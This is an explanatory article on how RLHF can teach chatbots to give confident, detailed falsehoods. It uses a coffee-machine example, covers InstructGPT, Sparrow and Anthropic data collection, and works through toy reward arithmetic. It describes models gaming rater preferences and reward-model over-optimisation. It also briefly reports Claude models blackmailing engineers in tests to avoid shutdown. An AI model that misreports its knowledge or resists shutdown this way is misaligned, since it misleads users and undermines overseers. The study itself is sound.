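# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in multi-turn dialogue, and how it can reward confident falsehoods

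## How a chatbot is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the program behind a chatbot, to produce replies that score highly with a second model, which has learned to predict what people prefer. Developers use it where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and most large developers have since adopted it. The people who supply the preferences cannot check every claim they read, so training on their choices may reward confident false statements. Researchers disagree about how much it does. Some attribute false statements mainly to earlier stages of training or to the way developers test models, and there is evidence that RLHF can reduce them.

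Suppose a user asks how to turn off the descaling light on a particular model of coffee machine, and the chatbot has no reliable information about that model. It could say in two sentences that a descaling cycle often clears the light, but that the reset differs between machines and the instructions are in the manual. Or it could give five numbered steps: empty the tank, fill it with descaler, run the liquid through, hold the steam button for eight seconds until the light blinks twice, and rinse. Four of these steps are sound general advice, but the chatbot made up the one about the steam button. The longer reply is a multi-part answer, which means it makes several separate claims or gives several steps. It also looks like a goal-directed answer, which is one that moves the user's request towards completion and is not vague, evasive or off-topic.

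### Pretraining and imitation

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

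The invented step can come from this stage, before any rater is involved. Manuals and repair forums contain many instructions to hold a button for some number of seconds, so a base model can produce one with a plausible number even if its training text never covered this machine. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model that fits its training text well should be expected to make errors of this sort even if the text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the paper ties the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

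Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers train the model to imitate example replies, usually ones that people have written or chosen. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers normally score only its predictions of the reply, so that it learns to answer rather than to write the user's questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 prompts with example replies from hired contractors. A model at this point can give either of the coffee-machine replies. If the example replies always gave a full set of steps, the model has learned to give one even when it lacks the facts. One rival explanation of false answers attributes them mainly to this imitation.

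### From comparisons to a score

A rater is a person paid to compare or score a model's replies. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine replies to the same prompt and asked them to rank the replies. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine replies yielded 36 pairs. Any two raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the data are quite noisy.

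A rater who compares the two coffee-machine replies probably does not own the machine, and sees only that one reply offers a solution while the other sends the user to the manual. Given that information, choosing the five steps is reasonable. Instructing raters to value honesty has a limited effect. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, told the raters at the AI company Anthropic that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Lambert also points out that the chosen reply is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

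The choices then become training data for a reward model, a model that gives any reply a single score. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, replacing the last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a number. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. It assigns each option a hidden strength and sets the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing the strengths as powers of e gives the form that RLHF uses:

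P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

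Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters actually made. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the five steps to the short reply, the best fit scores the five steps one point higher. That gap reflects how often raters chose the five steps, not how much better they are. The formula is also an assumption about people. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a reward model generally cannot represent the scoring rule behind real human choices.

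The reward model takes a prompt and a reply as input, and it is trained on raters' past choices. Neither the text nor the choices include a record of whether the steam button does anything. Because the reward model is built from a language model, it has some factual knowledge, and it can learn to give lower scores to errors that raters reliably caught. But accuracy affects the training signal only through raters' choices, so when raters could not tell whether a claim was true, the signal does not distinguish true claims from false ones.

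Bai and colleagues found a case much like the coffee machine example. They tested their preference model (their term for a reward model) on pairs of replies with a known better answer. In one pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better reply, the chatbot apologises, says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the worse one, it claims to have done the search and gives a fluent account of the Electoral College, with 270 electors and 250 votes needed to win. The true figures are 538 and 270. The model scored the false account much higher. This was the worst of its three confident mistakes on the test, and in all three it scored a thorough, well-written but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. Across the whole test, it picked the better reply 86% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had written the deceptive reply by hand, while the model had trained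 only on machine-written ones, which may be why it failed. The case shows that a reward model can make this mistake, but not how often it does.

### Training the policy

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, developers adjust the chatbot itself. They call it the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next words. The policy receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones rarer. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this way. No rater reads these replies before the score takes effect. The aim is to maximise the following quantity:

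E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the policy π to its probability under π₀, averaged over the policy's own replies. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the five-step reply ten times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so that reply carries a penalty of about 0.23, well below its one-point lead in score. If β is low enough, training can turn a modest preference among raters into something the chatbot does nearly every time.

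The penalty is older than chatbots of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used it to keep the policy near the original language model. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), it keeps the policy from settling too early on one kind of reply and holds it close to the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a reply is true, so if the starting model already gave the eight-second press a high probability, the penalty does nothing to discourage it.

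Training a policy against a reward model without enough restraint leads to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score rises while true quality falls. Bai and colleagues looked for signs of this by splitting their comparisons in half, training a separate preference model on each half, and training a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores were similar up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, scores from the model used to train the policy were higher than those from the other model, so part of the apparent gain was specific to the training model.

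Developers have since modified this method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. By Lambert's account, RLHF in 2026 is one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and merging several specialist models into one. AI judges now supply many of the comparisons, although leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset. A fault in a current chatbot's behaviour is therefore hard to attribute to human preferences alone.

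### What changes in a dialogue

A turn is one message by the user or the assistant, and a multi-turn dialogue has several of each. Before every reply, software joins the earlier messages, including the model's own, into a single text with markers separating the speakers, and the model continues from the end of it. In one of Lambert's example conversations, the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the assistant answers "Oh just 6". When the user asks if it is sure, the model has to continue from a text that includes that answer.

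In the coffee machine example, too, the chatbot's reply affects what information is available in the next turn. The user holds the button, sees no blinking light and reports back. The conversation now contains a confident false instruction, and the model may withdraw it or build on it, for example by suggesting that the user hold the button for twelve seconds. If the chatbot had sent the user to the manual instead, the user's next message might have contained the right page.

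Some developers collect preferences during multi-turn conversations. Raters at Anthropic chatted with the model, saw two replies at each of its turns, and picked one to continue the conversation. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. If a rater missed an error in the chosen reply, it was still in the conversation at the next comparison.

In the standard set-up for the reinforcement learning step, as Lambert describes it, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reply has no influence on the next prompt. The prompt may hold a long conversation, but nothing after the reply is scored, so the user's failed attempt with the steam button does not lower the score of the message that caused it. Developers who want to score what happens afterwards need further user messages. These can come from people or from a user simulator, a separate model that plays the user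 in training or testing. In self-play, one model writes both the user's and the assistant's turns.

### False claims and overconfident ones

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Definitions differ on whether the statement must be confident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "confident, plausible falsehoods". *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, counts any false information that a language model outputs as a hallucination.

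Expressed confidence is the certainty conveyed by a reply's wording or explicit statements, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. For a reward model, calibration instead means that its scores match how often raters choose one reply over another. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained only on comparisons for helpfulness was very well calibrated in this sense. Such a model can predict people's choices accurately and still give a false reply the highest score.

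Falsehood and overconfidence are separate problems, and a reply can have one without the other. "Hold the steam button for eight seconds" is false and overconfident. If the machine happened to work that way, the sentence would be true but still overconfident, because the model had no good grounds for it. "Some machines reset if you hold the steam button, but I'm not sure yours does" may raise a wrong possibility without overstating anything. RLHF could remove the hedges from a chatbot's replies without changing its error rate, and a test that only counts wrong answers would not detect the change. Dishonesty is a third problem. Ouyang and colleagues reasoned that measuring it would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which they could not infer, so they measured whether statements were true.

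OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain (decline to answer) when uncertain. But abstaining makes a chatbot less useful. Raters would be right to mark down a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know", even though it would never hallucinate.

### From rater to user

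*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists three explanations of hallucination, which it treats as complementary: the statistics of pretraining together with scoring that counts only accuracy, a mathematical argument that no language model can be right on every possible input, and training on human judgements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the usual version of the third explanation, in which raters prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, the reward model inherits that preference, and the chatbot learns to maximise apparent confidence at the expense of accuracy. This explanation depends on separate claims about the raters, the reward model, the chatbot and the user, any of which could be false.

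Training on human preferences rewards confident falsehoods only if raters often enough choose assured, complete replies over hedged ones when the assured reply contains an error they miss. If raters check the facts, or their instructions require them to mark down unsupported detail, the same training discourages confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues (2026) list RLHF among the effective remedies for hallucination.

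To reward confident falsehoods on prompts that no rater has judged, the reward model must have learned from the raters' choices to favour assurance, length or numbered steps, even when the content is false.

For training to produce confident falsehoods, the policy must also raise its score by giving more definite answers on questions where it lacks the information. It could instead earn the same reward by becoming more accurate, or by sounding sure only where it is likely to be right.

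Harm ultimately depends on the user. The Legal 500's *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (2026) summarises a review in which Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin distinguish three things that research on chatbot users often treats as one: scepticism, which is recognising that a reply is wrong or may need checking; verification, which is consulting another source; and reliance, which is using the reply in a decision. The owner of the coffee machine may doubt the eight-second press and try it anyway, since trying it is harmless. With a drug dose or a filing deadline, relying on an invented detail can do harm before anyone discovers the error.

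## How developers say they collect and score dialogues

Whether raters reward confident falsehoods depends partly on what they see when they choose, and the developers who designed the task are the main source on that. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in a few paragraphs of its launch announcement. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) has more than fifty pages on Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot that could search the web and show a passage supporting its answer. These accounts are good evidence of the procedures developers used and the faults they noticed, but neither shows how often raters' preference for confident answers led to a false one.

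### Who writes the two sides

Three practices are easy to confuse because in each, the user's side of the conversation isn't written by an ordinary user. People can write both sides, one model can write both sides, or a separate model can play the user.

Each of OpenAI's trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of example conversations for ChatGPT, and could use a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI converted its existing InstructGPT examples into dialogue form, mixed them with these conversations, and used the mixture for supervised fine-tuning.

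OpenAI gave this imitation of trainers as one reason for ChatGPT's false answers. Trainers write from their own knowledge, OpenAI said, but the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. For example, a trainer writing a conversation about the descaling light can check the manual first or choose a machine they own.

DeepMind used self-play, in which one model, Sparrow, wrote both sides of the conversation. Sparrow wrote the user's message, then a search query if the turn needed one, and then the assistant's reply, with a different prompt for each role. DeepMind used these conversations for reinforcement learning, not as examples for the model to imitate.

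The same project also used a separate model in the user's place. The researchers prompted Chinchilla, the language model on which they had built Sparrow, to list questions likely to draw out bad behaviour, and opened conversations with them. Chinchilla was a limited user simulator because it supplied only the opening message. Glaese and colleagues suggest a "league" of user models, each probing a different weakness, as future work. A separate simulator can stay fixed while the assistant learns, whereas training in self-play changes both sides of the conversation.

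The comparisons for ChatGPT's reward model and for Anthropic's assistant came from conversations in which people typed the user's messages and the model replied, not from any of these three practices.

| Data | User's turns | Assistant's turns | What training uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, example conversations | Trainers | Trainers, with model suggestions | The conversation, as a model to imitate |
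| ChatGPT, comparisons | Trainers | The chatbot | A ranking of alternatives to one message |
| Anthropic's assistant, comparisons | Raters | The chatbot | A choice between two replies at each turn |
| Sparrow, comparisons | A model, with raters choosing | A model, with raters choosing | A choice among several next statements |
| Sparrow, self-play | Sparrow | Sparrow | A score for each statement |
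| Sparrow, adversarial questions | A separately prompted model | Sparrow | A score for each statement |

A person who owns the coffee machine can try the advice and report that the light didn't blink, but a model playing the user has no machine to try it on. The prompt for Sparrow's user role describes someone "deeply curious" who asks natural follow-up questions to clarify the answers. A model given this prompt may ask what the steam button does, or even complain that it did nothing, but the complaint is a prediction of what a user might write and carries no information about whether the advice works.

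### What raters compare

To train ChatGPT's reward model, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot and picked one of the chatbot's messages at random. It sampled several alternatives to that message and asked trainers to rank them. It then trained the chatbot with Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated the process several times.

Because the chosen message could fall anywhere in a conversation, trainers sometimes ranked replies that followed a long exchange. The conversation stopped at each alternative, so trainers could not compare how it would have continued. If one reply gave five steps for the descaling light and another asked for the model number, trainers ranked them before the steps had failed or the question had led to anything. The announcement does not give the number of trainers or comparisons, the trainers' instructions,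 or how often they agreed.

Anthropic's raters chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. According to Glaese and colleagues, this set-up had two modes. In one, the rater picked the better reply every time, and in the other, the rater picked the worse one to draw the model into harmful behaviour.

Sparrow's raters read an unfinished dialogue and picked the statement that would continue it from several options, rather than asking questions of their own. They did this for the user's turns as well as the assistant's. Most comparisons had four options. For the assistant's turns, two replies typically came from the model's own knowledge and two followed a web search. Raters could also mark every option as bad, which pushed all their scores below zero. This partly answers Lambert's objection that a winning reply may only be the best of a poor set, provided the rater notices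 that the set is poor.

The researchers collected about 50,000 comparisons in this way and added some 23,000 from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quoted evidence. They recruited native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree, gave them tutorials with worked answers, and kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Raters still agreed on the preferred reply only 67% of the time in three-way comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues reported 73% agreement for pairs, but the two figures are not directly comparable because random choices would agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Glaese and colleagues note that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

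In a separate task, a participant saw one of 23 rules, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. The rules included not claiming to have a body, not giving medical advice, and not making assumptions about the user. The researchers used 14,576 such dialogues, along with ratings of ordinary conversations, to train a second reward model that estimates the chance that Sparrow broke a given rule.

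### How a single statement earns its reward

Sparrow's reinforcement learning started from a store of unfinished dialogues, which the researchers call a buffer. Some entries held only an opening question from a public dataset or the adversarial question-writer. Others were people's conversations with the chatbot, cut off at a random point.

At each step, the training program drew a dialogue from the buffer and added the prompt for whichever role came next. Sparrow wrote one statement, the reward models scored it, and the algorithm adjusted the policy. If the statement had the right format and its score passed a minimum, the program added it to the dialogue and put the longer version back in the buffer. A later step could then continue that dialogue, up to a limit of 12 statements.

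For an assistant's reply, the reward has this form:

R(s | c) = P(s | c) + (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(s | c) − (βT + γI)

In this formula, s is the reply and c is the conversation before it. P is the preference score, which combines two reward models, one of them trained only on statements without evidence. Rᵢ is the score for following rule i, and the formula averages these scores over all n rules. T is the length of the reply in tokens, and I is 1 if the reply breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The researchers made β very small, so each extra token lowers the total only slightly, and γ large, so a badly formatted reply lowers it a lot. Before adding the preference and rule scores, they put them on a common scale by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary.

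In an invented example using the two coffee-machine replies, the five-step reply has 120 tokens, the short reply has 40, β is 0.001, and both replies follow every rule equally well. If the five-step reply's preference score is one standard deviation above average and the short reply's is exactly average, the five-step reply gains 1 and loses 0.12 for length, while the short reply gains nothing and loses 0.04. A length penalty this small reduces the five-step reply's lead only slightly, from 1 to 0.92.

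The rules do not help much here either. The most relevant one requires Sparrow to make only statements that "could plausibly be true" and to avoid obvious falsehoods. The invented step, holding a button for eight seconds, is plausible, so it does not break this rule. Breaking one rule would also have a limited effect, because the rule score is an average over 23 rules.

When Sparrow played the user, its statements earned a preference score but no rule score, so it was trained to write the kind of next message that raters liked. Search queries also earned only a preference score. The researchers call this reward "myopic" because it did not depend on how good the eventual answer was.

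The assistant's reply had the same limitation, as it does in the standard set-up Lambert describes. Later researchers have tried rewarding a whole conversation or its outcome. In Sparrow, a false reply might drop out of the buffer if it scored low, but could go back in and become the starting point for more turns if it scored high. The 12-statement dialogues trained the policy to continue a conversation but gave it no signal about what an earlier statement had led to.

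### What raters can check

OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Besides the problem with imitation, it gave two reasons why this was hard to fix: there was no source of truth during reinforcement learning, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT could also claim not to know the answer to a question and then answer a slight rewording of it correctly, so its refusals were not a reliable sign of ignorance.

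On the day of the launch, MIT Technology Review (2022) quoted Teven Le Scao, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that fine-tuning on human feedback "won't solve the problem of factuality". Le Scao thought the problem could be fixed, mainly by having models look things up. OpenAI was already working on WebGPT, a model that searches the web and cites sources, and John Schulman of OpenAI said that ChatGPT might gain this ability within months.

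DeepMind had built search into Sparrow, and raters saw the result, a passage of up to 500 characters from a web page, beside the reply. Before picking the best reply, they judged whether each one was plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true. If a reply came with a passage, they also judged whether the passage convinced them that the answer was correct. The researchers trained the preference model to predict these judgements as well as the final choice. This let the evidence affect the reward, which ChatGPT's announced set-up did not provide for.

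When the best version of Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer both plausible and supported 78% of the time. This version was trained with reinforcement learning, but it also wrote eight candidate replies to every message, and the reward models picked the one to show. A version with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning scored 57% when it gave a single reply, and 76% when the reward models chose among eight. The 76% and 78% results are within each other's margins of error. Most of the benefit came from using human judgements to filter replies, and there is only weak evidence that also training the policy on those judgements helped further.

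A supported answer can still be false. Raters did not check the passage against anything else, and the researchers did not study how trustworthy its source was. If Sparrow had found a forum post about the steam button on a different coffee machine, a rater could reasonably have accepted it. The researchers saw a similar problem with their rules. Sparrow became no better at resisting attempts to get medical advice from it, and one possible explanation they offer is that it often found convincing search results to support that advice.

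To estimate correctness roughly, some of the researchers fact-checked 200 conversations, half with Sparrow and half with a prompted Chinchilla that could not search. The people in these conversations asked factual questions and follow-ups, and did not try to trick the chatbot. The researchers rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, and took the comparison with Chinchilla as some evidence that search and training on the quality of evidence had made answers more correct. The check was small, and the people doing it knew the system. The researchers add that anyone looking for mistakes would find them easily.

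The participants also rated Sparrow as trustworthy or very trustworthy in around 70% of conversations, more often than the version without search. They gave one rating for a whole conversation, while the researchers judged correctness turn by turn, so the two percentages do not show whether participants withheld trust when a conversation contained errors.

Before seeing a reply, raters said whether Sparrow should search for evidence. In about 7% of cases they wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, and in roughly half of those they changed their minds after reading the reply. Some of the other cases had innocent explanations, such as a medical question that Sparrow rightly declined to answer. But a rater who stops wanting evidence after reading a reply is less likely to catch an invented detail in it.

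### Why the scores favour goal-directed answers

In the announcement, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy and attributed this partly to over-optimisation and partly to trainers, who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". This is the developer's most direct statement that its comparisons favoured multi-part answers, and since it is unflattering, there is little reason to doubt it. OpenAI did not say there how strong the preference was, or whether the longer answers contained more errors. Later experiments have measured biases towards length and lists in raters and reward models.

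According to the same announcement, the model would ideally ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but it usually guesses what the user meant. OpenAI did not explain why, but its way of collecting comparisons may be part of the reason. A clarifying question makes no visible progress until the user replies, and trainers who rank single messages don't see that reply, so they may prefer a guess, which looks like an answer.

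In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user pastes some code that isn't working, and ChatGPT asks for more context. The user says that an error never surfaces and suspects the channel, a feature of the Go programming language that passes values between parts of a program. ChatGPT then suggests that the code never closes the channel and offers a line to close it, but the pasted code already has one. ChatGPT words this wrong diagnosis fairly carefully, calling it "one potential issue" and asking again for details. In a single comparison, a trainer who did not reread the code would see a relevant diagnosis with a fix.

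In Anthropic's design, raters had a task in mind and continued the conversation from the reply they chose, so choosing a vague reply meant having to send another message. This should make them good judges of whether a reply helps with the task. They had no such advantage in judging whether it was true, unless they knew the topic. A reward model trained on their choices would then get a much clearer signal about usefulness than about accuracy. This is an inference from the design, and Anthropic's researchers did not report testing it.

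DeepMind's rules required Sparrow to address the user's queries clearly and stay on topic, either by giving relevant information or, if the user was unclear, by asking a clarifying question. For each comparison, the researchers also added a reply taken at random from another conversation, so that the preference model would learn to give off-topic text a low score. The rules did not distinguish correct answers to a query from answers that included a made-up step.

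Glaese and colleagues also tried training on the preference score alone. People then chose the chatbot's replies over the prompted baseline's far more often, but the chatbot also broke the rules more often when people tried to make it do so. Adding the rule scores and adversarial questions to the training reduced the violations. Raters' preferences in ordinary comparisons therefore didn't capture everything the developers wanted, although most of the rules aren't about factual accuracy.

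One result suggests that Sparrow became less willing to abstain. The BBQ test gives a short passage about people from different social groups and asks a question about them. Some passages leave the answer open, so the right response is "I don't know". On these questions, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means that every biased answer follows the stereotype. The researchers attribute much of the rise to the model abstaining less often. This is only weak evidence that training on preferences discourages models from admitting ignorance, because the test concerns stereotypes and because Sparrow had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which could account for part of the change.

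In the ChatGPT announcement, OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing untruthful output compared with earlier models. Its example was a trick question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then answered the question as an explicit hypothetical. The example shows that one RLHF-trained model can do better than another, but it can't show the effect of RLHF compared with leaving it out, because InstructGPT was also trained with RLHF.

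### Accounts from 2026

In the 2022 papers, people made most of the comparisons. Lambert's description of 2026 has AI judges supplying many of them and does not specify what the remaining human ratings cover. *How Anthropic aligns its models*, an item in the newsletter Data Points, partly answers this for one company. It reports that Anthropic's standard RLHF data came from chat and did not cover agentic tool use, in which a model carries out tasks by operating software. This detail comes from Anthropic's research into earlier Claude models that blackmailed engineers in tests to avoid being shut down, which the company traced to the pretrained model and not to badly designed rewards.

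The case is about blackmail, but the same thing could happen with false statements. If raters mostly see everyday questions, a model could keep a habit from pretraining of inventing details about obscure coffee machines, because few comparisons would involve it. RLHF would then have failed to remove the fault without having rewarded it. To tell whether this happened with a given chatbot, one would need to know which conversations the raters saw and how they were told to handle claims they couldn't check, and the newsletter's remark about chat data doesn't include either.

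In September 2026, a short video clip circulated in which Diogo Almeida, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, made a much stronger claim about RLHF. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried it under the title *Jev模型创始人：GPT为什么“不知道也要硬答”？*, which translates in part as "Why does GPT insist on answering when it doesn't know?" According to the site's summary, Almeida said that this habit may come from the aim of RLHF itself. Because the training keeps fitting the model to human preferences, an unsure model may tend to give an answer that sounds right instead of saying that it doesn't know.

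The remark probably comes from a conference talk, *What's next after RLHF?* (Almeida, 2026), rather than an interview. Almeida told an audience at the AI Engineer World's Fair that a model which doesn't know will err towards whatever it expects people to prefer. In the talk's example, a user sent ChatGPT a recording of fart noises, described it as their own music, and was praised for its eerie atmosphere. The site's summary does not identify the recording the clip came from, but an article on the same Chinese site, 朱's *Jev周末爆了*, retells this talk at length, with the same example and the same complaint about answering without knowledge.

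Almeida had made a similar case before. AI Council's conference speaker page, *Diogo Almeida*, summarises a talk from around May 2026 in which Almeida argued that suiting human preference and doing a task correctly are different targets. Almeida also gave a real interview in September, on a podcast by the investment firm a16z. In *Jev创始人*, the Chinese transcript published by 龙, Almeida says that people judge how good a model is, so the industry has been optimising the judge.

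Almeida gave the fullest version of the argument when answering a question at the World's Fair, saying that pretraining is not the problem and that hallucination is intrinsic to optimising for human preference. Almeida attributed this to an asymmetry in the reward model, where a reply's lack of confidence is easy to see and therefore easy to punish. Almeida left unstated the other half of the asymmetry, which is that a confident error is much harder to see. In the coffee machine example, anyone reading the reply can see the words "I'm not sure yours does", but they can't tell from the text that the steam button does nothing. Almeida had a few minutes left, called the subject very complicated, and gave no measurements.

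As a co-author, Almeida knows how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, but there are reasons to treat the talk with caution. Exame's *Ele ajudou a criar o ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Almeida left OpenAI in 2024, so the talk is not first-hand evidence of how the company trains its models now. Almeida also runs TypeSafe, which raised $40 million and sells a model called Jev as an answer to the faults of RLHF. Jev, launched on 15 September, returns decisions with probabilities instead of text. Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can’t hallucinate* points out that Almeida was the fourth of 20 authors on the InstructGPT paper, and that other researchers had developed RLHF years earlier.

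The claim also goes further than OpenAI's explanation. In 2022 the company named the lack of a source of truth, the drawbacks of caution and the mismatch between trainer and model, but did not mention raters or reward models penalising doubt. The notes for the talk, which the conference later renamed *Jev CEO* (2026), also point out that the InstructGPT researchers had reported fewer hallucinations than in GPT-3, the model before fine-tuning. That result is hard to reconcile with hallucination being intrinsic to optimising for preference, but it is compatible with a weaker claim, that RLHF removes some false statements while making the chatbot sound more certain of the rest.

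## Theoretical arguments that reward can favour a confident guess

Almeida gave no numbers for the claim that training on human preference makes a chatbot answer when it doesn't know, but simple arithmetic shows when the claim would hold. The scoring rule below is invented for illustration and is far simpler than a real reward model.

### When a guess pays

A chatbot can abstain, which scores 0, or make a claim that is true with probability p. The rater gives the claim +1 if it seems right and −k if they notice an error. They notice a false claim with probability d.

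A true claim earns +1. A false claim also earns +1 if the rater misses the error, and loses k if they catch it. The expected reward for making the claim is therefore:

p + (1 − p)·(1 − d) − (1 − p)·d·k = 1 − (1 − p)·d·(1 + k)

Suppose k is 3. If raters catch every error (d = 1), a claim with a 60% chance of being true earns an average reward of −0.6, and the average is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. If raters catch one error in five, even a claim that is certain to be false earns an average of 1 − 0.2 × 4, or +0.2, so the chatbot gains by answering every question. For any k, this is true whenever d is below 1/(1 + k), which is 25% when k is 3.

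A claim certain to be true still earns 1, while one certain to be false earns 0.2, so a chatbot that has the right answer does best to give it. The rule fails only when the chatbot must either guess or admit that it doesn't have the answer. The same training could therefore reduce false statements on subjects where the chatbot has the right answers and increase them on subjects where it doesn't.

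A heavier penalty could make up for inattentive raters, but only if they rarely object to true statements. With d at 0.2, raters would have to deduct 19 points instead of 3 to bring the threshold back to 0.75. If they also wrongly marked 5% of true claims as errors, a claim certain to be true would earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0 on average, the same as saying "I don't know".

In a dialogue, the next turn can reveal an error that the rater missed. If half of the missed errors came to light when the user tried the advice, the chance of detecting an error, d, would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and a claim that was certain to be false would earn −1.4. This helps only if the response is scored after the next turn, but the standard set-up scores it before then.

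Many replies hedge a claim instead of stating it flatly or abstaining. Suppose raters always deduct half a point for a hedge, because they can see it, and deduct 3 points when they catch an error in a flat claim but only 1 when the claim is hedged. If a claim has even odds of being true, hedging reduces the average deduction for errors by 1 point when raters catch every error, but by only 0.2 when they catch one in five. Hedging would therefore raise the average score with the attentive raters and lower it with the inattentive ones. This example illustrates Almeida's asymmetry, which depends on how much raters dislike hedges and how often they catch errors. The conference organisers, AI Engineer, express a similar reservation in their notes, where they describe the strong form of Almeida's claim as a causal interpretation, "not a universal law".

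### Several claims in one reply

Suppose a reply makes six independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, and raters add up the points for each claim. A claim earns 1 point if it is true or if raters miss that it is false. Raters catch 20% of false claims (d = 0.2) and subtract 3 points for each (k = 3). A reply with one such claim earns 0.84 points on average. A reply with six earns 5.04, even though it has about a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of containing at least one error.

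The claims in a real reply are rarely independent. If all six depended on the chatbot having identified the right coffee machine, they might all be true together 80% of the time, and the expected reward would still be 5.04.

The five-step reply about the descaling light earns 4 points for its sound steps and 0.2 for the invented step about the steam button. Leaving out the invented step would lower the chatbot's score by 0.2 points. If raters caught more than a quarter of such inventions, leaving it out would raise the score.

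Adding up marks is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that raters give the whole reply +1 if they notice no error and −3 if they notice any. If each of the six claims has a 4% chance of being false and caught, raters find an error in about 22% of these replies. The six-claim reply then scores 0.13 on average, while a single claim still scores 0.84, so under this rule the chatbot should say less.

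The result changes again if raters only have time to check one claim in each reply, picked at random. They then find an error 4% of the time however long the reply is, so six claims earn 0.84, the same as one. If raters even slightly prefer thorough answers, the longer reply earns more. OpenAI's remark that its trainers preferred answers that looked more comprehensive suggests that extra parts did earn something, but it does not show which of these rules is closest to what trainers did.

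### How training enlarges a small preference

Reinforcement learning does not simply copy the raters' split. For the objective described earlier, an average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy has a known form, which is also the starting point for direct preference optimisation:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The optimal policy π* takes each reply's probability under the starting model π₀ and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. A smaller β makes the factor grow faster.

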